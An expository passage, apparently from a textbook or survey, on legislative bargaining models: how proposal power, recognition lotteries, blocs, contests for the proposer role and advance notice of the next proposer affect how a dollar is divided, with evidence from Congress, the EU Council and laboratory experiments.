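The subjects in these experiments were mostly students bargaining with strangers over small sums. The 60 tokens that a proposer in the silent groups failed to obtain were worth $1.20, at 50 tokens to the dollar. Legislators bargain over far more money, which might make them less willing to turn down a modest offer on principle. They also deal with the same colleagues for years, so they have more chances to retaliate than subjects who change groups after every game.

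### Spending and influence in legislatures

In a legislature, it is much harder to observe what a proposer gives up for each vote, and proposers are rarely chosen at random. Researchers have repeatedly found that parties in coalition governments receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute, a pattern known as Gamson's law. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that the prime minister's party, as the proposer, will receive more than its proportional share.

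Frechette and colleagues show that a proposer premium can go undetected in such data. They simulated 198 elections in which every player followed the stationary equilibrium, and applied the kind of statistical analysis researchers use for ministries. Shares rose with votes, even though extra votes gave a bloc no additional bargaining power. In half the elections, blocs with more votes were also more likely to propose, and as proposers they took two thirds of the money, often with the small bloc as their partner. Their gains from proposing therefore appeared in the analysis as an effect of votes.

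The largest party usually gets the right to form a government, so the same confusion could affect studies of ministries. Seats and ministries are even more closely related in real governments than in the laboratory. Frechette and colleagues attribute this partly to seats and real bargaining power tending to be correlated when there are many parties. Their simulation shows that a proportional division is weak evidence against proposal power, but it does not measure the size of that power in actual cabinets.

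Public spending is a more direct measure of the proposer's advantage. Knight (2005), in *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power*, studied how the US Congress allocated transport projects to districts in 1991 and 1998. He treated members of the committee that drafted the legislation as having proposal power. They obtained more project spending for their districts than other representatives did, as bargaining models predict. The evidence was more mixed on whether the size of the advantage matched the theory. Knight also tested other explanations, including party-based ones.

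Comparing committee members with other legislators is difficult partly because members seek out committees that suit them. A representative whose district badly needs roads has more reason to join a transport committee, and might have obtained more road money without joining. Berry and Fowler (2016), in *Cardinals or Clerics*, addressed this by using decades of data on federal spending and committee assignments to follow the same members over time. They compared the change in spending in a member's state or district when the member gained a position with the change for members whose positions stayed the same.

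Their summary of this work, *The power of committee chairs*, reports that in the Congresses that sat from 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee obtained twice as much as other senators in earmarks, which are sums that legislators direct to particular local projects. But senators about to join the committee were already obtaining just as much as its members. Berry and Fowler found that an ordinary committee seat had little effect across almost all committees and kinds of federal spending. Members did not even gain more money in their committee's own field, such as farm spending for members of the Agriculture Committee.

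This makes it less certain that the extra transport money in Knight's study came from proposal power, but an average over many committees could conceal a real advantage on one of them. An ordinary committee seat is also only a rough proxy for the proposer's role in the model, because dozens of members may sit on the committee that drafts a bill while only a few decide what goes into it.

The results for chairs are closer to the model. Members who became chairs of Appropriations subcommittees obtained much more spending in the area their subcommittee controlled, at the expense of its ordinary members. In a follow-up study, Berry and Fowler measured influence more broadly, using a score for how far a member's bills progress, campaign contributions, and the value of lobbying contracts held by the member's former staff. Ordinary committee seats again mostly mattered little. Becoming a chair had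 large effects, and the score for progress on bills was roughly flat before the appointment, rose sharply with it and stayed high while the member was chair.

That timing makes it unlikely that chairs merely gain influence gradually with seniority. The right to propose is harder to separate from the job's other powers. Chairs direct most of the committee's staff, decide which subcommittee receives a bill and can refuse to hold hearings, so they have both the positive and the negative rights that Cox and McCubbins distinguish. Their gains therefore do not measure the proposer premium alone.

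Some parliaments use a lottery to give members the chance to bring a bill. In the Canadian House of Commons, a draw determines the order in which members outside the government can put forward their own bills and motions. Britain and New Zealand also hold ballots, although New Zealand draws bills rather than members. A draw among members avoids selection bias, because those near the top differ from the rest only by chance. Comparing the later election results of the two groups, for example, can show what the opportunity to propose is worth to a member.

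Evidence from a draw for the right to introduce a bill would not show how a proposer divides a surplus with the colleagues whose votes are needed. A member's bill may concern animal welfare or road signs and involve no fixed sum of money. Other members can often amend it, and its sponsor may benefit from the publicity even if it never becomes law. The winner of the draw could therefore gain a good deal without taking anything from other members.

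## Unequal chances and competition for the right to propose

A lottery for the proposer's role need not give every member the same chance. An assembly could give larger parties more tickets, or give its chair an extra one. Kalandrakis (2004) proved in *Proposal Rights and Political Power* that, for any division of the dollar, some set of recognition probabilities makes that division the members' expected shares in a stationary equilibrium. This holds for any discount factors and any voting rule under which a winning coalition still wins when another member joins it. Whoever sets the weights of the lottery can therefore set members' expected power, provided that they play that equilibrium.

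In one of Kalandrakis's examples, a proposal needs the votes of member 4 and at least two of the other three members, and δ is 0.5. If the four members propose with chances of 30, 26, 24 and 20 percent, and choose their partners in a suitable pattern, each expects exactly 25 cents of the dollar, even though member 4's veto would normally be an advantage. (The paper swaps the second and third chances, which would make the shares slightly unequal.) In another example, a proposal passes if and only if member 1 votes for it, but she expects only a ninth of the dollar if she proposes about 3 percent of the time. Her δ is 0.75, so waiting is worth about 8 cents to her, and the other members can win her vote by offering that much.

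The proof works backward from the intended division. If members expect those shares, this determines the share needed to win each member's vote and the proposal each member would make. The only unknown is each member's chance of proposing. Kalandrakis considers an adjustment that raises the chances of all members who would get less than intended, then scales everyone's chances so that they total 100 percent. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of chances unchanged.

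With those chances, nobody gets less than their target. If anyone did, the scaling would reduce the chances of any proposer who was not also below target, so everyone with a chance of proposing would have to be below target. Members with no chance of proposing receive at most the price of their vote, which is no more than their target. The shares would then add up to less than a dollar, which is impossible because every proposal divides the whole dollar.

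Voting rights still matter under the theorem. With the lottery's weights fixed, a different quota or more patience can change what members expect to receive, but only within limits. For example, if Alice makes every proposal in a three-member committee with majority rule, no combination of discount factors can reduce her share to zero.

### How large an advantage has to be

Small changes in the weights may have no effect on expected shares. Suppose a three-member committee has simple majority rule, unlimited rounds and patient members. Alice proposes half of the time, and Bob and Carol a quarter of the time each. All three still expect a third of the dollar. Alice keeps two thirds when she proposes and gets nothing otherwise, because Bob and Carol make offers only to each other, so she averages one third. Bob and Carol average the same because they receive more offers, which makes up for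 proposing less often.

Once Alice's chance of proposing is above one half, receiving fewer offers from the other two can no longer offset it. If her chance is *p* and the other two split the rest equally, her expected share is *p*/(2 − *p*).

| Alice's chance of proposing | Her expected share | Her share when she proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 67% | 50% | 75% |
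| 90% | 82% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A designer who wants to give Alice half of the dollar on average must therefore let her write two thirds of the proposals. Writing more proposals changes the shares she actually receives before it raises her average share. When she writes half of them, she gets either two thirds of the dollar or nothing, for an average of one third.

### When a higher chance lowers a member's share

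With a deadline, a higher chance of proposing can be a disadvantage. Baron and Ferejohn noted this in their original paper, and Lee and Sethi work through a case in which Alice has a 36 percent chance of proposing, Bob 33 percent and Carol 31 percent. There are at most two rounds, two votes pass a proposal, delay does not reduce the value of a share, and everyone gets nothing if both proposals fail.

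Whoever proposes in the second round takes the whole dollar. Before that proposer is drawn, Alice can expect 36 cents on average, Bob 33 and Carol 31, so a first-round proposer must offer them those amounts to win their votes. Each proposer buys the cheaper of the other two votes.

| First proposer | Chance | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 36% | 69 | 0 | 31 |
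| Bob | 33% | 0 | 69 | 31 |
| Carol | 31% | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Expected share | | 25 | 33 | 42 |

Alice is the most likely to propose but expects the smallest share, because her vote costs too much for anyone else to buy it. If Bob and Carol have equal chances of proposing, Alice's expected share falls from 33 cents to about 22 as soon as her chance exceeds one third. She needs a chance of about 46 percent to get back to 33 cents.

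This does not happen with unlimited rounds. If no proposer included Alice, she would expect to be left out in later rounds too, so the share she would accept would fall until proposers included her again. With the same chances of 36, 33 and 31 percent, patient members would all expect a third. Eraslan showed that in the unlimited game a member with a higher chance of proposing never expects less than a member with a lower one. Lee and Sethi also cite Montero's result that a member can sometimes gain in that game by giving part of her chance to someone else.

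Lee and Sethi tested the two-round case with 198 students in Amsterdam. Groups of three divided €60, and each student played 30 games in changing groups. There were four versions:

- In the baseline, 48 students played the game described above.
- Another 54 had the same chances in the first round but 70, 26 and 4 percent in the second. In theory, the member with the middle chance then earns the most.
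- For 48 students, a rejection in the first round led straight to a draw in which one member won the whole €60.
- For the remaining 48, a computer cast the votes and accepted any offer worth at least as much as waiting.

A higher chance of proposing did not reduce earnings in three of the four versions. In the version with the automatic second round, however, the member with the highest chance earned €20.20 on average, less than the €22.33 earned by the member with the middle chance. This gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the last five games. Even in this version, the member with the lowest chance earned only about €17.50, although the theory predicts that this member will earn the most.

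The prediction failed because proposers often bought the more expensive vote. In theory, the member with the highest chance of proposing should receive money in 36 percent of first-round proposals, and the member with the lowest chance in all of them. In the last five baseline games, the member with the highest chance received money in 80 percent of these proposals and the member with the lowest chance in 70 percent.

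The small difference in prices does not explain why many proposers chose the more expensive partner. In the baseline, Alice would lose only €1.20 by choosing Bob instead of Carol. With second-round chances of 70, 26 and 4 percent, the same choice would cost her €13.20. Yet at the end of both versions, about 40 percent of proposals with a single partner still included the more expensive one. Lee and Sethi suggest that subjects may prefer partners whose chances resemble their own, use the chances as a cue for whom to choose, or feel that a higher chance entitles a member to more.

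In the second half of the experiment, subjects could spend up to €1 to improve their odds of getting the role they preferred. In the baseline, they should have paid for the lowest chance of proposing, which in theory is worth €25.30, compared with €20 for a randomly assigned role. But in every version, more than 70 percent of those who paid anything paid for the highest chance. They were about as keen to have it in the version where it lowered their earnings as in the others. A committee with a deadline should therefore not count on the chair's vote being expensive to offset the chair's extra chance of proposing.

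### Blocs and party leaders

Members of a party often vote together, so the party resembles a single member with several votes. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, study how much such blocs can expect to receive when members are patient and every bloc has the same chance of proposing. Suppose a bloc with two votes costs five cents and members with one vote cost two cents each. Proposers will then buy two single votes instead, and the bloc's expected share will fall until its votes cost no more than other votes. In equilibrium, a bloc with twice as many votes as another usually expects twice as much.

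The weights that matter are the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions as the actual vote counts. By this measure, the blocs of 45, 45 and 9 votes in the experiment by Frechette and colleagues each have a weight of one.

Very small blocs can expect a larger share of the benefits than of the votes, since an equal chance of proposing is worth more to them than their votes. In the original Council of Ministers of the European Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number. But Snyder and colleagues calculated that if Luxembourg had proposed a sixth of the time, it could have expected almost 5 percent of the benefits. As proposer, it would have given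 about 71 percent of the benefits to other countries in return for their votes and kept 29 percent. If each bloc's chance of proposing is instead proportional to its votes, there is again an equilibrium in which the blocs' shares of the benefits are proportional to their votes.

In a lottery among individual members, a bloc of *m* members who share a single objective holds *m* of the *n* draws, because its members do not care which of them wins. Suppose two of five patient members form such a bloc under simple majority. They propose 40 percent of the time, and when they do, they need only one more vote and keep 80 cents of a dollar between them, whereas a lone proposer would keep 60. On average they still get only 40 cents, the same total as two separate members, because the others make them fewer offers.

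With a third member, the bloc has a majority. It keeps everything when it proposes, and no one else can pass a proposal without it. If δ is 0.9, the bloc's expected share is 94 cents, although it wins only 60 percent of the draws. An equal lottery over seats is fair to individual interests only if the seats are independent, which they would not be if one AI model filled several of them.

A party could also let its leader make all of its proposals. Choate, Weymark and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Bargaining and Partisan Delegation*, ask when this would benefit the members who give up their right to propose. In their model, Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar, and only Alice and Bob belong to the same party. Alice and Bob each value a dollar for the other at α dollars, where α is less than 1. If all three have equal chances of proposing, someone from the party proposes two thirds of the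 time. If Bob gives up his right, Alice proposes with chance π and keeps the whole dollar. Bob votes for this because he values her gain.

Both of them prefer this arrangement only if three conditions hold:

- π > 2/3
- α > 1/(3π − 1)
- δ < 2[(3π − 1)α − 1] / {(1 + α)[π(2 + α) − 2]}

For example, if Alice would propose 90 percent of the time and α is 0.8, Bob gains only if δ is below about 0.77. If he is more patient than that, Carol has to offer him more for his vote, and delegation would give her fewer chances to do so.

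If Alice only takes over Bob's draws in an equal lottery, π is two thirds and Bob has no reason to agree. Delegation becomes attractive when the rules give a leader a greater chance of proposing than the members have combined. But Choate and colleagues assume that a leader cannot enforce party discipline. A leader who can reward or punish members might get their draws anyway.

### Competing for the role

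Members may also be able to improve their own chances of proposing, for instance by lobbying the chair or winning over a mediator. Yildirim (2007), in *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, models this as a contest before each round, in which members exert otherwise unproductive effort to become the proposer. In a simple version, a member's chance of proposing equals that member's share of the total effort.

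Members compete for the difference between what they would keep as proposer and what they could expect otherwise. With three identical members under simple majority, let *v* be what each expects after subtracting the cost of effort. The proposer gives one other member δ*v* in exchange for a vote and keeps 1 − δ*v*. Each of the other two has an even chance of receiving δ*v*, and so expects 0.5δ*v*. The prize for winning the contest is therefore 1 − 1.5δ*v*.

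In this kind of contest, three identical members spend two thirds of the prize between them. What remains of the dollar is 3*v*, so

3*v* = 1 − (2/3)(1 − 1.5δ*v*), which gives *v* = 1/(9 − 3δ).

When δ is 0.9, each member expects about 16 cents, compared with 33 under a free and equal lottery. Each member still has a one-in-three chance of proposing, but will vote for a smaller share because they expect to spend effort again after a rejection. The table gives the results in cents for different quotas.

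| Votes needed | Total spent on effort | Proposer's share with a contest | Proposer's share with an equal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 52 | 86 | 70 |
| 3 | 17 | 50 | 40 |

Yildirim proves that identical members always waste less effort when a proposal needs more votes, because proposing is then worth less. When members are unequal, a slight advantage in lobbying may bring no net gain. In an example with marginal costs of effort of 1, 1.02 and 1.05, the members propose about 36, 34 and 30 percent of the time, but each expects 16 cents. The lowest-cost member spends more effort to make up for receiving fewer offers. With costs of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, that member proposes 56 percent of the time and expects 31 cents, while the others expect 14 and 4 cents.

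Yildirim also considers a mixed system in which part of each member's chance of proposing is fixed and the rest depends on effort. Members with a larger fixed chance put in at least as much effort as otherwise identical members. Giving some members a larger fixed chance may therefore encourage them to compete harder for the rest.

In Yildirim's contest, effort raises a member's chance of proposing but doesn't guarantee it. Ali (2015), in *Recognition for sale*, studies an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always proposes and everyone pays their bid. If no member has a veto, the first proposer takes the whole dollar, however patient the members are.

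This follows because at most one bidder in such an auction can expect to do better than by losing. Before bidding, each of the other members expects only the payoff from losing. A loser can at best join the winner's coalition and receive δ times what they expect from the next auction. Their expected payoff therefore cannot be more than δ times itself, and since δ is less than 1, it must be zero. At least *n* − 1 members are in this position, so any proposer can find *n* − 2 others who will vote yes for almost nothing. With the proposer's own vote, that is enough to pass a proposal if nobody has a veto.

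If the members are identical, the bids use up the whole dollar on average. Requiring unanimity does not help them, because everyone expects nothing from the next auction and so accepts an offer of nothing now. If one member has lower bidding costs than the others, a veto may force the proposer to share with that member, but with nobody else. In Ali's three-member example with δ = 0.5, the member with the lowest bidding costs expects half of the dollar. If either of the others proposes first, they must offer that member a quarter.

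A chair who profits from the competition may not want to restrain it. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, consider a designer who chooses both the quota and the rules of the contest. This designer never loses from members' effort and may also want them to have equal chances of proposing. A quota of one vote is then always among the best choices. Under this quota, the winner of the contest needs nobody else's agreement and takes everything. This makes the prize as large as possible, and the designer can handicap the stronger contestants to even out the chances. However, lowering the quota does not always help the designer. Fu and colleagues construct a case with seven members in which requiring five votes is better for the designer than requiring four.

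Their conclusion depends on effort being useful, as it may be when executives compete for promotion by doing good work. Lobbying a committee chair better fits Yildirim's assumption that the effort is wasted. In either case, members can have equal chances of proposing under a rule that leaves everyone except the proposer with nothing.

### Who chooses the weights

Assemblies often set their own rules, so the member who proposes the recognition weights can also gain a proposer's advantage. Eguia and Shepsle (2012), in *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage*, model an assembly that votes on its recognition rule before dividing a dollar. One member proposes a rule that sets each member's chance of being recognized in the first round of bargaining. If a majority rejects the rule, all members have equal chances in that round. Members have equal chances in any later round, whether or not the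 rule passes.

In the equilibrium that Eguia and Shepsle emphasise, the member who drafts the rule proposes with probability (*N* + 1)/(2*N*) in an assembly of *N* members. The (*N* − 1)/2 most senior of the other members each propose with probability 1/*N*, and the rest never propose. With five members, the drafter proposes 60 percent of the time and two senior colleagues 20 percent each. Those two each expect 20 cents of the dollar, the same as under an equal lottery, so they accept the rule. If proposers choose their partners at random, the drafter expects 40 cents and the two junior members 10 cents each. An equal lottery as the fallback therefore does not protect the junior members, because a majority can vote for a different rule.

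The author could achieve the same result with any two partners. Eguia and Shepsle attribute the preference for senior ones to the wish to win re-election. A district that replaces its representative gets a newcomer with the lowest rank, so a seniority rule gives voters a reason to keep their current one. In the simplest version, this reason applies only to districts whose representatives rank in the upper half, since the others lose nothing by choosing someone new. The model also has equilibria in which the author favors a different majority. It therefore explains how a seniority rule can last better than it explains why an assembly would adopt one.

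A higher quota for changing the weights limits what the author can take. If the five-member assembly needed four votes to depart from equal chances, the author would have to satisfy three colleagues and could take only a 40 percent chance of proposing. Under unanimity, all four colleagues would each insist on an expected share of at least 20 cents, so the author would gain nothing.

The draw must also be free from influence. Ali examines a partial sale, in which the auction winner gets a fraction of the chance to propose and an equal lottery allocates the rest. With three members and δ at 0.9, selling a tenth of the chance raises the proposer's share from 70 cents to about 72, and members spend about 6 cents on bids. Selling half raises the share to 81 cents and the spending to 35 cents. Every reduction in what the chair can sell helps, so a public draw would be useful even if members could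 still influence the process in other ways.

Choosing who should hold the tickets is harder. With one ticket per party, a large party could split in two to get a second one. Giving one ticket per seat removes that incentive, but a majority that acts together can still take nearly everything. Limiting the bloc of three in the five-member committee to an expected 60 cents would require cutting its chance of proposing from 60 to about 13 percent. If a simple majority can change the weights, the bloc can vote to restore the original ones.

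## Rotation and advance notice of the next proposer

An equal lottery restrains a proposer because any member who votes no might write the next proposal. This restraint weakens if members already know who will write it. Committees often reveal the next proposer by publishing a calendar, taking turns in a fixed order or naming the next chair early. The table compares four procedures for five patient members who divide a dollar by simple majority and get nothing if they never agree.

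| Procedure | What members know about the next proposer when they vote | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| New draw after each rejection | Nothing | 60 cents |
| New draw, with the result announced one round early | Who it will be | The whole dollar |
| Fixed rotation | Who it will be, and the order after that | The whole dollar |
| Draw without replacement | Only that it will be someone who has not yet had a turn | 50 to 60 cents |

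In a draw without replacement, nobody proposes again until all five have had a turn. A fixed rotation spreads turns just as evenly, so its very different result comes from everyone knowing the order in advance.

### Why advance notice makes votes cheap

Suppose Alice makes the first of two possible proposals, and everyone knows that Bob will make the second. If Alice's proposal fails, Bob will take the whole dollar, so Carol, Dan and Eve have nothing to gain by voting no. Alice needs only two of their votes and can get them for nothing, or at most a cent each, even though Bob votes against her. Adding earlier rounds does not change this result, because each earlier proposer is in the same position as Alice.

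Ali and colleagues prove that members need to know much less than this, and that the argument does not need a final round. The *one-period predictability* of a procedure is the number of members whom everyone can rule out as the next proposer before voting on the current proposal. If this number is always at least *q*, and *q* is less than *n*, the first proposer takes the whole dollar in every stationary equilibrium, for any discount factors below 1.

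The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the proposer pays somebody. Suppose there are five members, a quota of three and a δ of 0.9, and the most Alice pays any partner is 10 cents, to Bob.

1. In a stationary equilibrium, Alice buys the cheapest votes she can. The two members she leaves out must therefore cost at least 10 cents each, or she would replace Bob with one of them. With Bob, that makes three members whose votes cost 10 cents or more. In general there are at least *n* − *q* + 1 of them.
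2. At least three members cannot propose next. Three and three make six, and the committee has only five members, so someone must belong to both groups. Suppose it is Carol.
3. Since Carol cannot propose next, anything she expects after a rejection must come from another member's offer. Her vote costs at least 10 cents today, so some possible next proposer must offer her at least 10/0.9, or about 11 cents.
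4. That proposer now pays somebody at least 11 cents, so the same reasoning applies again. Someone must receive at least 12 cents in a later round, then 14, and after 22 rounds more than a dollar, which is impossible.

Any positive payment leads to the same contradiction, so Alice pays nothing. Even if Carol is very likely to propose two rounds from now, this does not help her, because the next proposer will already have taken everything.

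The result requires members to vote yes even when they receive nothing, so a little spite or hope could overturn it. Ali and colleagues show that a dislike of inequality need not change the outcome if members are very patient. A member who rejects an unequal proposal is likely to face another in the next round, perhaps from an even worse position.

A committee can also reveal too much about the next proposer without naming them. Suppose an assembly of 101 members draws its next chair one round early, and chairs recognise only their own known allies. If no member has more than 50 allies, everyone can rule out at least 51 members as the next proposer. Under simple majority, that is enough for the current proposer to take everything.

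### When members know only a little

Ali and colleagues also work out what happens when members can rule out fewer than *q* of their colleagues. In this version, every member has an equal chance of proposing in each round, but members learn something about the next draw before the current vote. Suppose that three patient members then have chances *a*, *b* and *c* of proposing next, from lowest to highest. The first proposer's average share is

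(3 + 2*a* + *b*) / (3 + 6*a* + 3*b*).

If members learn nothing about who will propose next, each of the three has a one-third chance, and the current proposer keeps two thirds of the dollar. If they learn that one particular member will not be next, the chances are 0, one half and one half, and the proposer's average share rises to 7/9, or about 78 cents. If they know exactly who will be next, the proposer keeps everything. If they get only a strong hint, with chances of 5, 5 and 90 percent, the proposer still keeps 91 cents.

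The average of 78 cents combines two cases. After a rejection, the member who cannot propose next expects 11 cents and the other two expect 44 each. If that member is Bob, Alice buys his vote for 11 cents and keeps 89. If it is Alice, she has to pay 44 cents for a vote and keeps only 56. She would keep 67 cents without advance information about the next proposer, so the information benefits her only when it rules out someone else.

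With five members, ruling out one, two or three of them raises the first proposer's average share from 60 cents to 66, 80 and 100 cents, respectively. The first exclusion adds much less to the share than each later one. In a very large assembly, where the proposer starts with about half of the dollar, ruling out a quarter of the members raises the proposer's share to 60 cents, and ruling out 40 percent raises it to 75.

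The information does not have to be perfect either. Suppose at least *q* members always have no more than a 1 percent chance each of proposing next. If δ is 0.9, Ali and colleagues' general limit implies that Alice gives no partner more than about 8 cents. The limit is weaker for very patient members, at about 50 cents when δ is 0.99, but the actual payment may be much smaller. In the three-member formula, which assumes patient members, the proposer keeps 98 cents when the chances are 1, 1 and 98 percent.

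### Why unanimity removes the effect

Under majority rule, Alice can leave out the next proposer, whose vote costs the most. Under unanimity, she has to buy it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take turns in that order, all three must agree, and δ is 0.9. Let *p* be the share each proposer keeps. Bob can get *p* in the next round by voting no, so his vote costs 0.9*p*. In the next round Carol would be in Bob's position and get 0.9*p*, which is worth 0.81*p* to her today. The three shares must add up to a dollar, so *p* is 1/2.71. Alice gets about 37 cents, Bob 33 and Carol 30.

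As the members become more patient, these shares approach a third each, even though everyone knows the entire future order of proposers. Alice must now include Bob even if he demands more than Carol, so a large demand from Bob no longer implies a large demand from Carol. The proof for majority rule therefore fails at its first step. Ali and colleagues conclude that the extreme result requires both advance information and the power to leave someone out.

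### Drawing without replacement

A draw without replacement also spreads turns evenly, but members don't know who will propose next until each draw. Working backward through Kim's case of five members and at most five rounds shows why the first proposer keeps only about half of the dollar.

| Round | Members who have already proposed | Votes the proposer must pay for | Price of each vote | Proposer keeps |
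|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | δ/3 | 1 − δ/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | δ/4 | 1 − δ/2 |

The proposer in the fifth round takes everything. Members who have already proposed expect nothing from that round, so their votes are free in the fourth. Two free votes give a proposer a majority, so the proposer in the third round also takes everything. In the second round only one vote is free. The three members still waiting for a turn are equally likely to propose next and take the dollar, so each expects a third of it, and the proposer pays δ/3 for one of their votes. If Alice's first-round proposal fails, she gets nothing, so the other four each expect a quarter of the dollar.

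This procedure also lets members rule someone out as the next proposer, but in the first round they can rule out only Alice. Her situation resembles the unlucky case in the three-member example, where she kept 56 cents. Ruling her out makes the other members' votes more expensive, because they gain her chance of proposing next, whereas ruling out one of them would make that member's vote cheaper. From the third round onward, members have enough information for a proposer to take everything, as in Ali and colleagues' theorem. This hurts Alice in the first round, because her vote will be worth nothing once her turn has passed.

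If a new cycle begins after everyone has proposed, Alice can still expect a small share after a rejection. With patient members, she would expect about 7 cents and the others 23 each, so she keeps 53 cents when she proposes. Kim proves that when δ is 1, this procedure gives the proposer less than an ordinary lottery does, unless the quota is one vote or unanimity. The difference is small in large assemblies, at most about 3 cents with 19 members and less than a cent with 99, whatever the quota.

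The benefit also depends on keeping the order of proposers secret. If the committee draws all five names at the start and publishes the list, it has created a rotation, and Alice can take the whole dollar.

*One Bite at the Apple* (Kim 2017) reports an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, in which proposers were drawn without replacement in groups of three and seven. The money shrank by 20 percent after each rejection, so the theory predicts that under majority rule the first proposer keeps 60 percent in groups of either size. Most proposers instead split the money about equally with the partners they needed, keeping roughly half in groups of three and a quarter in groups of seven. Kim notes that they kept less than proposers in earlier experiments with ordinary lotteries, but the study did not run both procedures itself.

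The failed proposer's vote should have been the cheapest in the second round, but few subjects tried to buy it. In groups of three, about 83 percent of second-round proposals that included only one partner excluded the failed proposer. Kim then ran a version in which chance decided who could not propose. Subjects excluded that member only 46 percent of the time, so much of the exclusion in the main experiment looks like retaliation. Retaliating cost the second proposer money but did not strengthen the first proposer, who could expect nothing after a failure with or without retaliation.

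### Predictability in the laboratory

Agranov and colleagues directly tested whether advance notice strengthens a proposer. Groups of three divided a prize by majority rule, with one, two or three possible rounds and no loss from delay. In the three-round games at Irvine, subjects learned either who would propose next, one member who would not propose next, or nothing about the next proposer. At Caltech, the three-round games always revealed the next proposer. Between 33 and 57 students played each version, and the results below come from the second half of their games, when they had some experience.

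All fallback payoffs were zero in the three-round games. In the shorter games, one member who was not the first proposer had a fallback of 90 percent of the prize, and the other two members had 5 percent each. These payoffs approximate what members could expect from the missing rounds. For example, a member about to propose in a final round could expect nearly everything, so the two-round game replaces that round with a 90 percent fallback for that member. When the next proposer is known, a player who reasoned perfectly would therefore treat all three lengths almost alike, though the shorter games require less reasoning.

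The table shows the average share of the prize that first proposers received when their proposals passed, and how many of all first proposals were "equal". A proposal is equal if the shares of everyone in the coalition differ by no more than 5 percent of the prize, even if it leaves one member out.

| Game | University | Predicted share | Observed share | Equal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | Caltech | 95% | 70% | 15% |
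| Two rounds | Caltech | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| Three rounds, next proposer known | Caltech | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| One round | Irvine | 95% | 61% | 14% |
| Two rounds | Irvine | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Three rounds, next proposer known | Irvine | 100% | 43% | 83% |
| Three rounds, one member ruled out | Irvine | 76% | 43–44% | about 60% or more |
| Three rounds, nothing known | Irvine | 67% | 41% | about 60% or more |

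For the three-round games with a known next proposer, the last column covers cases where someone else would propose next. Equal proposals were less common when the first proposer would also propose second (32 percent at Caltech and 71 percent at Irvine).

In the three-round games at Irvine, advance notice made almost no difference to the proposer's share. The predicted share rises from 67 to 100 percent as members learn more about who will propose next, but the observed share stayed between 41 and 44 percent. Caltech proposers did better in games of every length, but Caltech had no three-round game in which the next proposer was unknown, so it is unclear whether advance notice helped them.

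Part of the explanation is that proposers often did not recognise which member would vote yes for less. In the one-round game, this is the member with the low fallback, and almost everyone saw this. In the two-round game, it is the member with the 90 percent fallback, because the next proposer will leave that member out. Among proposals with a single partner, 12 percent at Caltech and 66 percent at Irvine went to the wrong member. Voters had similar trouble. In one-round games, members in a strong position were much more likely to vote no, but at Irvine this difference had disappeared by the three-round games.

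Agranov and colleagues argue that complexity leads people towards equal splits. A proposer who cannot tell what others will accept may prefer a safe offer. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a dollar, and that she will get *d* if he refuses. He then accepts an offer of *x* with probability *x*, so her expected gain over a refusal is *x*(1 − *x* − *d*). This is largest when *x* is (1 − *d*)/2. If she expects nothing after a refusal, she should offer half. If she expects an average share of a third, she should offer a third, the same as in the ordinary lottery. Uncertainty therefore produces an equal split only if Alice is also pessimistic about the next round or ignores it.

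A fixed taste for fairness explains the results less well, because it should also affect votes in the simplest games. In those games, the inequality of an offer had no detectable effect on votes once the analysis accounted for the voter's own share. Unequal offers did lose votes in the three-round games at both universities. Given how people voted, proposers at Caltech would have earned the most by keeping 76 percent of the prize in one-round games, 69 percent in two-round games and 53 percent in three-round games. At Irvine, the figures were 73, 59 and 51 percent.

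However, the three-round games differ from the others in more than complexity. Everyone in them has the same fallback payoff, which makes equality a more natural standard, and a rejected proposal can still lead to a fairer one. In a one-round game, rejecting an unfair offer gives 90 percent of the prize to one person. People who care about fairness might therefore act on it only in the longer games. Comparing one-round and two-round games avoids most of this problem because both have the same fallback payoffs. Equal proposals still rose from 14 to 51 percent at Irvine, though only from 15 to 25 percent at Caltech, where students score much higher on mathematics tests. This supports complexity as a cause of more equal proposals. The evidence that complexity affects voting is weaker, since inequality had no statistically significant effect on votes in the two-round games.

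Advance notice may matter more to experienced legislators, who have staff to work out the consequences and can ask colleagues what they would accept. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler's judgement that congressional committees appear to meet the theorem's conditions. Committee chairs' large gains are consistent with this, though the chairs' other powers could also explain those gains.

### The European Union's rotating presidency

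The presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member governments negotiate and adopt EU laws, passes to a different government every six months, in an order known years ahead. Since 2009 the rotating presidency has not covered foreign affairs or the summits of national leaders, but its holder still runs most of the Council's daily work.

Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, distinguishes the presidency's power over the schedule from its power over proposals. The presidency uses the schedule to decide which laws receive attention and meeting time. Its power over proposals comes from maintaining the single text that governments negotiate over, suggesting compromises and choosing when to call a vote. It also meets governments one at a time to find out what they would accept. Proposers in Agranov and Tergiman's experiment gained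 a good deal from this kind of information.

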